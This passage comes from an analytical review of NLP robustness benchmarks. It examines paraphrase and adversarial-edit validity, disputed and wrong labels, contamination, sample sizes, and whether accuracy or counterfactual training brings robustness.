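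Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, probably because they chose the same option number every time. Their consistent scores are therefore not evidence of robustness.

Despite the lower scores, Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, so at a tau of 0.9 about 28 pairs swap. Brittlebench appears to count a ranking as changed after a single swap, which would make its 63% figure a much stricter measure. By that standard, the rankings of Lunardi and colleagues could have changed on all six benchmarks.

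Whether the ranking changes also depends on which models are compared. A model loses its lead over another only if its score falls further than the other's by more than the lead. In the paraphrase study, average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so many pairs were too far apart for a change of a few points to reverse their order. In Brittlebench, several of the six open models were within three points of the model ranked next to them.

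Paraphrases also change model rankings less than some other changes do. Putting quotation marks around the questions lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0% but Qwen3 4B's only from 75.7% to 68.5%, so the smaller model overtook the larger one. Across the six open models, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, but 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94, so the paraphrases changed the order about as much as two or three such swaps would.

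Lunardi and colleagues also averaged out much of the variation. They created 1,000 mixed test sets, choosing one of the six wordings at random for each question, and ranked the models by their median score. A wording that a model handles badly therefore affects only about a sixth of the questions in each set. Romanou and colleagues applied each perturbation to the whole benchmark, so a model's weakness to a particular perturbation had its full effect on the score.

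## When is a failed test the fault of the test?

A robustness test counts an error whenever a model's answer differs from the stored label, which is fair only if the label is still correct after the edit. If the edits change the right answer in a share v of the items but the tester keeps the old labels, a perfect reader scores 1 − v. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that as few as 65.5% of an attack's edited sentences may be valid, in which case a perfect reader would lose 34.5 points.

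### Edits that change the answer

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, AdvGLUE, by attacking items from GLUE, an older collection of tasks. It includes SST-2, MNLI, the smaller inference dataset RTE, and QNLI, which uses SQuAD's text to ask whether a sentence answers a question. They ran five word-level attacks, including TextFooler, against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. Each successful attack then had to pass four filters:

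1. The edited text also fools the other two models.
2. The attack changed no more than 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five crowdworkers agree on a label.
4. That label is the original one.

The table shows what happened to every 100 successful attacks, averaged over the five methods. The last column gives the share of items that people rejected, out of those that reached them.

| Dataset | Didn't fool the other models | Changed too many words | People disagreed | People chose another label | Kept | Rejected by people |
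|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 70% |

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the attacks change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The table doesn't support that, because the two automatic filters removed 77% to 82% of the attacks before anyone read them. Some of the removed attacks may have been valid, such as edits that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa.

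The rejection rates in the last column may also be higher than those for attacks in general. If an edit changes the right answer, every competent model will "fail" on it, so keeping only the edits that fool all three models favours invalid edits.

People rejected far fewer test items with typing errors than items with synonyms. On SST-2, they rejected 22% of the items from TextBugger, which inserts typing errors, and 63% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. On MNLI the figures were 35% and 78%. Readers can usually work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but not which word the attack replaced. Some odd sentences still passed, such as a negative film review in which an idea is now "far smaller funny than the original". At least four of five people evidently still read it as negative.

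Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to about 35% of AdvGLUE's test items, which they considered already valid. These items come from CheckList, ANLI and similar sources, or contain added distractors. Items with added tautologies are only roughly valid, since Naik and colleagues' annotators had agreed with the original label on 85% to 91% of such items.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler more closely, along with GeneticAttack, another synonym search. They asked people to rate whether each edit preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the paper's minimum of 4. A grammar checker also found more errors after the edit in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

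Jin and colleagues had reported that people gave TextFooler's original and edited film-review sentences the same label 92% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a sentence can change its meaning and still be a negative review. A sentiment test only requires the correct label to stay the same. But one of TextFooler's edits changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its answer from positive to negative, and many readers would too.

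Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by requiring the new words and sentences to be much more similar to the originals and rejecting any edit that introduced a grammatical error. On the three review datasets where people rated the results, the meaning score rose to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on five sentiment and inference datasets.

The fall in the success rate doesn't mean that most of the original successes were invalid, because a stricter search has fewer words to try and some of the excluded words would have been fair replacements. Nearly all of the fall came from the similarity limits. Without the word similarity limit, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points. Some of the remaining successes are clear failures of the model. For example, BERT classified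 "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changed its answer to positive when "film" became "films".

Even a dictionary of synonyms doesn't guarantee valid edits. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, studied PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from the dictionary WordNet but ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses. For example, "recommend" can mean "commend" or "urge", but only "commend" fits "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news stories, 20.2% were replaced with a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% with a synonym for the wrong sense. A program judged the senses, so these shares are approximate. The task was to name each story's topic, which usually stays the same after a clumsy substitution, whereas sentiment and inference labels are easier to change.

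Testers increasingly use a language model to check their edits, which is cheaper than asking people, but the model also makes errors. Tran's model judge accepted 67% of the edits that were supposed to preserve meaning and 15% of those that were not, so it could distinguish the two groups. But it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", and it rejected some edits that added a persona or emotional phrase, which changes the message but not the correct answer.

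### Answers that people dispute

Sometimes the edit is harmless but the original item never had a single right answer. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers 1,532 items from a task about choosing the likelier explanation of an event.

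In one SNLI item, a person glides under a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Of 100 new annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. In another item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

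Carelessness probably explains little of this, because workers first had to pass a test of easy items, and about one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) points to a more likely cause, finding that in about 46% to 47% of the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, it is unclear whether the two sentences refer to the same thing. Bowman and colleagues had illustrated this problem with two sinking boats.

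The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, if the labels of all other items are correct. Five votes are too few to settle a close case. If 60% of all annotators would choose entailment and 40% neutral, a panel of five picks neutral 32% of the time. If the split is 90% to 10%, the panel picks the less popular label less than 1% of the time.

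Nie and colleagues found that the models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa, were almost always right on items where people agreed strongly but could "barely beat a random guess" where people agreed least. Most of the errors that the models shared were on these low-agreement items. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because if 52% of people choose one label, a randomly chosen person would also be marked wrong 48% of the time. Madaan and colleagues likewise concluded in 2024, in a comment quoted in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), that most predictions marked wrong concern questions on which people may disagree.

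Annotators can disagree because several answers are acceptable or because some of them made mistakes. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes VariErr, a 2024 dataset that separates these cases on 500 of the MNLI items by having labels validated in a second round.

Disputed items matter in a robustness test because a model, like people, may be close to undecided on them. A typing error that changes its answer from entailment to neutral on the parachute item hasn't caused a misreading. Dropping such items would also remove the kind of ambiguous sentences that users write. Testers can avoid both problems by reporting results separately by level of agreement. The sample in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) would allow this, since it draws ChaosNLI items about equally from low, medium and high disagreement.

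### Wrong labels and broken questions

Wrong labels in the original benchmark usually make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a task has two possible labels and a share e of the items is mislabelled, regardless of which items the model finds hard. A model with true accuracy A then gets a measured score of A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e, because it gains credit when its error matches a wrong label. If a label-preserving edit lowers its true accuracy from A to B, the measured drop is (A − B)(1 − 2e). With 10% of the items mislabelled, a true fall from 95% to 75% appears as a fall from 86% to 70%, or 16 points instead of 20.

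The bias reverses when the tester selects items because models fail on them. The test then contains a larger share of wrong labels, as the hardest TACRED examples did.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of fifteen benchmarks, three of which test reading comprehension. They gave every question to several language models and inspected each one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty. They then counted the errors of 24 models and settings available in January 2025:

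| Dataset | Questions sampled | Removed | Relabelled | Questions left | Errors due to the benchmark | Average errors left per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 184 | 91% | 2.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 164 | 82% | 9.9 |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 209 | 77% | 6.6 |

Most of the removed questions were so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. Others, in SQuAD 2.0, came from careless attempts to write unanswerable questions. For instance, a crowdworker changed "is" to "isn't" and produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

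The models also made real errors. None answered all 164 remaining SQuAD questions correctly. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest with three errors each, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, made 35. Four models and settings made no errors on HotpotQA, and one made none on DROP.

Cleaning the data also exposed a pattern that label errors had hidden. When asked which of two events in a passage happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the order of two events correctly and then answered with the earlier one.

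Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that some model got wrong, so they would have missed any faulty question on which every model gave the stored answer. The true number of faults is therefore at least as high as the number in the table.

### Tests that a model may have seen

Recent models may have trained on older tests such as AddSent, HANS and CheckList. If a model has memorized the clean items but not the edited ones, its clean score is inflated, and the drop in score between clean and edited items is too large. If it has memorized the edited items, the drop is too small.

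A high score on an old public test therefore doesn't show whether a model has the skill being tested or has memorized the answers. A lower score on reworded questions doesn't prove memorization either, because clumsy rewording also lowers scores. Edits that change the correct label offer another clue, since a model that has memorized an item may repeat the old answer after the edit, but a model that overlooked the edit would also repeat it.

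A better check is to write new items by the original method and give both sets to two models, one of which finished training before the old test appeared. Suppose the earlier model scores 70% on the old items and 66% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 94% and 80%. The earlier model can't have seen either set, so its 4-point drop suggests that the new items are slightly harder. The recent model's score drops 14 points, and a plausible explanation for the other 10 is that it memorized some of the old items. The comparison is rough, because the same items can be harder for one model than for another. For HANS, published in 2019, it is also hard to find an earlier model that can follow written instructions.

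Keeping the test secret prevents part of the problem. Wang and colleagues published only a small development set for AdvGLUE and run submitted models on the hidden test set themselves. But many hidden items are edited sentences from GLUE's public development sets, so a model may still have seen the originals and their labels.

### Too few items

GPT-3.5 made no errors on 28 rearranged TACRED sentences about people's ages, but this sample is too small to show that its true error rate is near zero. If a model's true error rate is p, its chance of making no errors on n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 28 items, 3/n is about 11%, so the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of one sentence in nine. The score rose from 96.4 to 100 after the edit, a difference of one sentence.

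Larger samples narrow the range slowly. The perfect scores on 184 HotpotQA questions are still consistent with an error rate of 1.6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 questions without an error. The items also have to be independent. A thousand HANS sentences from one template differ only in their nouns and verbs, so they are strong evidence about that template but weak evidence about others.

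### What a sound test reports

A tester should have people label a sample of the edited items without showing them the old labels, and report how many labels changed and how many items the labelers disagreed on. When there are too many edits to read, a reasonable substitute is to compare an automatic judge with human annotators, as Romanou and colleagues did.

The test also needs a human baseline from people who didn't help select the items. AdvGLUE's baseline came from annotators who had also helped select its items. Wang and colleagues compared one of five annotators, chosen at random, with the majority of all five, and reported agreement of 85% to 92% on the four datasets in the table above. But they had kept only items on which at least four of the five agreed, so the expected agreement could not fall below 80%. The baseline was 89% on attacked MNLI items, while the average qualified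 worker matched the dataset's labels only 80.4% of the time on unedited ones. Attacks don't make sentences easier for people to read, so the two figures can't be used as a before-and-after comparison.

Every score should come with its number of items and a confidence interval, and the clean and edited scores should come from the same items. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 clean items and 78% on 1,000 edited ones. If these are different items, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points, so the drop could easily be chance. If they are the same items, and the edit changed 30 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the margin is about 1.2 points, so the drop is probably real.

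## Does higher accuracy, or training against the tests, bring robustness?

A sound robustness test takes a lot of work, from checking the edits to finding a fair human baseline. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness because a model's clean score largely shows how robust it is. They claim that a model that has mastered a task gives the same answer however the input is presented.

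### Accuracy and consistency

They tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 100 examples from each of six datasets. The models' average accuracy was highest on IMDB film reviews (97%) and BoolQ's yes/no questions about passages (92%), and lowest on GPQA's graduate-level questions (45%).

Each example came in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). The noise conditions were a clean prompt, a prompt with its spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and a prompt with a random string added at both ends. An example counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer in all 24.

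Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the models and datasets. On IMDB, all nine models had accuracies of 95% to 97%, but their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee such consistency. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of being right about any review in any configuration, and its errors are independent. Its chance of being right about a given review in all 24 configurations is then 0.96 to the 24th power, or about 38%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated this baseline for each model and got 33% to 54% on IMDB, far below the consistency they measured.

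The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that every review is equally hard. A model is likely to miss the same few sarcastic or mixed reviews each time. If it always gets 96 reviews right and always gives the same wrong answer to the other four, its accuracy is still 96% but its consistency is 100%. Beating the baseline shows that errors cluster on certain items, which we would expect of almost any model.

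The correlation also comes mostly from differences between datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 45% to 97% across the six datasets, but only from 95% to 97% across the models on IMDB. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a more accurate model is also more consistent than another model on the same task.

In the study, two models with similar accuracy differed widely in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. On the fitted line, one point of accuracy corresponds to only 1.05 points of consistency, and a 22-point gap on 100 questions is too large to attribute to chance. On MMLU, the same models were 6 points apart in accuracy and 40 points apart in consistency.

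Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.91, between average performance and robustness across the datasets of ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. But on one dataset, FinQA, the least accurate of the 14 models, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest robustness score. It got 4% of the questions right and scored 63% for robustness, while the most accurate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 47% right and scored 59%. ToRR's measure depends on how much a model's score on a question varies between versions, and the score of a model that is always wrong doesn't vary.

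### Stable answers based on shortcuts

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, and they limit their conclusions to light changes that preserve the meaning, noting that the results may not hold for strong adversarial attacks. Results also depend on which light changes are tested. In their study, no setting explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in scores on any dataset, whereas in Brittlebench a few quotation marks halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

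A model can also be stable under noise and still rely on shortcuts. If a classifier treats "horror" as a sign of a negative review, replacing spaces with tabs probably won't change its answer, because the word is still there. A strong shortcut can even make a model more consistent. A tester has to change the cue or the correct answer to expose the shortcut, and none of the 24 configurations does either.

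In relation extraction, a high clean score can't replace a test of entity bias. On Re-TACRED, LUKE's F1 fell from 88.9 to 39.4 when DREB replaced the entity names. This doesn't contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' result, because they studied prompted models and LUKE is fine-tuned.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, studied the link between accuracy and robustness under distribution shift. Their benchmark, BOSS, has one training dataset per task and three test sets from other sources. They trained many versions of T5, varying the model's size, the length of training, the number of examples and the number of parameters that training could change. They then compared each version's score on the familiar data with its score on the unfamiliar data. Three main patterns emerged across the benchmark's five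 tasks, and sentiment analysis, question answering and natural language inference each showed a different one:

- **Sentiment analysis:** the two scores rose together along a straight line, but the score on unfamiliar data rose more slowly, so the gap between them widened.
- **Question answering:** the score on unfamiliar data rose slowly at first and much faster once the score on SQuAD had passed a certain point.
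- **Natural language inference:** the score on unfamiliar data mostly fell at first and then rose, forming a V.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and the task later. In natural language inference, as a model gets better at spotting word overlap, it improves on MNLI but gets worse on data where overlap misleads. This explanation fits the HANS results, but the V-shaped curve is weak evidence for it because, in the example they plot, accuracy on ANLI stays between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

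The table compares a fine-tuned T5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had examples from the training dataset in its prompt. The figures are accuracy in percent for sentiment and inference, and F1 for question answering:

| Task | Test set | Fine-tuned T5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews (T5's training source) | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| | DynaSent | 47.4 | 77.2 |
| | Tweets (SemEval) | 49.9 | 65.3 |
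| | Film reviews (SST) | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Inference | MNLI (T5's training source) | 89.4 | 68.1 |
| | ANLI | 36.2 | 49.5 |
| | Contracts (ContractNLI) | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| | Pairs written by GPT-3 (WANLI) | 63.3 | 49.5 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (T5's training source) | 93.1 | 82.8 |
| | Questions written to fool models (AdversarialQA) | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| | News articles (NewsQA) | 63.8 | 50.4 |
| | Quiz questions with search results (SearchQA) | 37.5 | 64.1 |

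GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than T5 on all three training sources but better on five of the nine other test sets. Scores on the training sources would therefore have been a poor predictor of which model does better on other data. Yuan and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's training data may have included any of these datasets, which weakens the comparison.

T5's losses are also larger than a typical change of source would cause, because Yuan and colleagues preferred test sets on which it did badly. After training on Amazon reviews, T5 scored 92.7% on IMDB, higher than on Amazon. Yuan and colleagues left IMDB out and used SST for film reviews, partly because T5's score fell more on SST.

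Two models with the same clean score can also differ greatly on unfamiliar data. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa on all of SNLI and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI examples. Both then scored 92.6% on SNLI. On six difficult inference test sets, including the three rounds of ANLI, RoBERTa averaged 42.6% and Gemini 65.9%.

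Fine-tuning made both models more accurate on SNLI but less accurate on harder data for the same task. Gemini's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 92.6% on SNLI, while its average on the difficult sets fell from 76.9% to 65.9%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on SNLI and fell from 64.8% to 59.6% on the difficult sets. On five easier test sets, Gemini gained 2 points and GPT-4o mini lost 3.

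### A small dose of the test

Another approach is to train a model on the kind of example it fails. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith trained models on a few items from a robustness test to find out why the models had failed it. They distinguish three outcomes:

| Score on the robustness test | Score on the original benchmark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Stays high | The original training data lacked such examples |
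| Stays low | Stays high | The model can't easily learn to handle them |
| Recovers or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because each has its own shortcuts |

The first outcome can require very little data. On the word-overlap and negation stress tests, the inference model ESIM recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% as many as in MNLI's training set.

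A quick recovery doesn't show that the model has learned the skill the test is named after. ESIM also needed only 100 examples to close the gap on the numbers test, which is hardly enough to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules can score above 80% on this test. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those items are neutral. ESIM had probably learned such rules, which would also explain why its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items fell.

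For question answering, Liu and colleagues trained BiDAF on 400 passages with AddSent distractors. The model recovered more than 60% of the lost F1, but its score on ordinary SQuAD passages fell by 7%. They suspect that it had learned to ignore the last sentence, a weakness that Jia and Liang had exposed by moving the distractor to the start. The same trade-off appeared for inference from tables in *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), where further training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved RoBERTa's results on altered tables but worsened them on the original tests.

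### Training on edits that reverse the label

Counterfactual training data is meant to remove shortcuts more generally. For each original example, the training set also includes a slightly edited version with a different label. If "horror" appears in both a negative review and its positive revision, the word no longer predicts either label. Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers edit film reviews and SNLI pairs in this way. For each revision of an SNLI pair, the workers changed only the premise or only the hypothesis.

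The edited SNLI pairs were no better as training data than ordinary ones. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 original pairs, those pairs plus their edits (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On MNLI, the model trained with the edits did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Without the third set, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of more data for an effect of the edits.

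On the negation stress test, the model trained with edits did worse than both others. The edits may have added so little partly because they repeat most of the original text. The set with edits contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such edits can even do harm. For example, if a premise mentions two children eating pizza, an editor might turn the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The model can learn from this pair that the verb matters. But "two" now appears under both labels, so the model may learn to ignore it and then label a hypothesis about three children as entailed. The edits cancel out useful cues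 that the editor leaves unchanged, as well as misleading ones like "horror".

They show this mathematically for a simple linear model with one group of misleading cues and two groups of reliable ones. In each original example, all three groups point to the correct label. The edit changes the label but reverses only the first reliable group, so in the edited copy the second reliable group and the misleading cues still point to the old label, which is now wrong. Over both copies, the second reliable group has zero correlation with the label, and the model gives it no weight. Under their assumptions, the model makes larger errors than one trained without edits if the edited group carries less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

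Joshi and He then tested this on real edits, sorted by type. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI pairs at a time, half of them originals and half edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns of the table are the types of edit in the test, and the figures are accuracy in percent:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
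|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements raised accuracy on word replacements by about 5 points and lowered it on every other type. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that overlaps with several others, transferred better. For both word replacements and insertions, testing only on the type used for training would have shown an improvement.

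The edits transferred better in question answering. When Joshi and He put 683 word replacements into a BoolQ training set of 9,427 examples, accuracy rose on every type of edit they tested, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed quantities. But adding more BoolQ edits made results worse on MultiRC, another reading dataset.

The benefit may also disappear with stronger pretrained models. BERT scored about the same on MNLI after training on the SNLI edits (60.2%) as after training on ordinary pairs (59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower after training on the edits (70.0%, compared with 73.8%). The edits also strengthened a known shortcut, since a negation word in the hypothesis went with contradiction even more often in the edited set than in ordinary SNLI pairs. On MNLI items that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edits and 63.3% after training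 on ordinary pairs.

Results for sentiment analysis are more encouraging. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that training on reviews rewritten by a language model improved a classifier's accuracy on most unfamiliar datasets, usually by more than training on crowdworkers' revisions did. But training on human revisions worked best when the test reviews had also been revised by people. The paper suggests that this is because those training and test reviews resemble each other, so part of the gain may come from learning how crowdworkers edit.

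### Newer remedies

More recent methods also have language models write the edits, which is cheap but doesn't ensure variety. *SALAD* (2025) turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa, but leaves out neutral pairs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a prompt for editing only the premise. Because the same hypothesis then appears with different labels, a model can't rely on the hypothesis alone. It could still rely on word overlap, which changes with the premise. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), the model that writes an edit also supplies the label, so its misreadings can enter the training data as wrong labels.

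Another approach is to repair the input before the model uses it. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) damaged instructions with typing errors and synonyms, then had Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 restore them. On SST-2, the damage lowered accuracy by 13.4% of the clean score. When the models corrected the instruction repeatedly, without extra training, the loss shrank to 6.5%. A version fine-tuned on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean text reduced it to 3.6%.

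Averaged over all their tests, the loss shrank by 44% without training and by 59% with it. The extra gain from training is less certain to carry over elsewhere, because some of the training pairs came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions. Repairing an instruction also doesn't change any shortcuts in the model. MixDebias, by He and colleagues, does target one shortcut, entity bias, but it uses the same kind of name swaps as DREB.

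Stacey and colleagues offer a stricter test, because they measured every remedy on datasets they had not used for training or tuning. They replaced up to 1,500 of the 10,000 training examples. Choosing replacements that GPT-4o mini had misclassified didn't help. The average on the difficult sets was 59.4%, compared with 59.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of those replacements may have had wrong labels.

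Giving priority to more complex examples improved results on the difficult sets, and short examples written by the model improved them on the easier ones. Longer and more complex examples written by the model helped on both. For the difficult sets, however, the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o mini before fine-tuning, when it averaged 64.8%. Fine-tuning lowered that score by about 5 points, so a remedy has to gain that much just to match the original model. The models that Stacey, Agrawal and their colleagues trained date from early 2025 or before, and none is a reasoning model.
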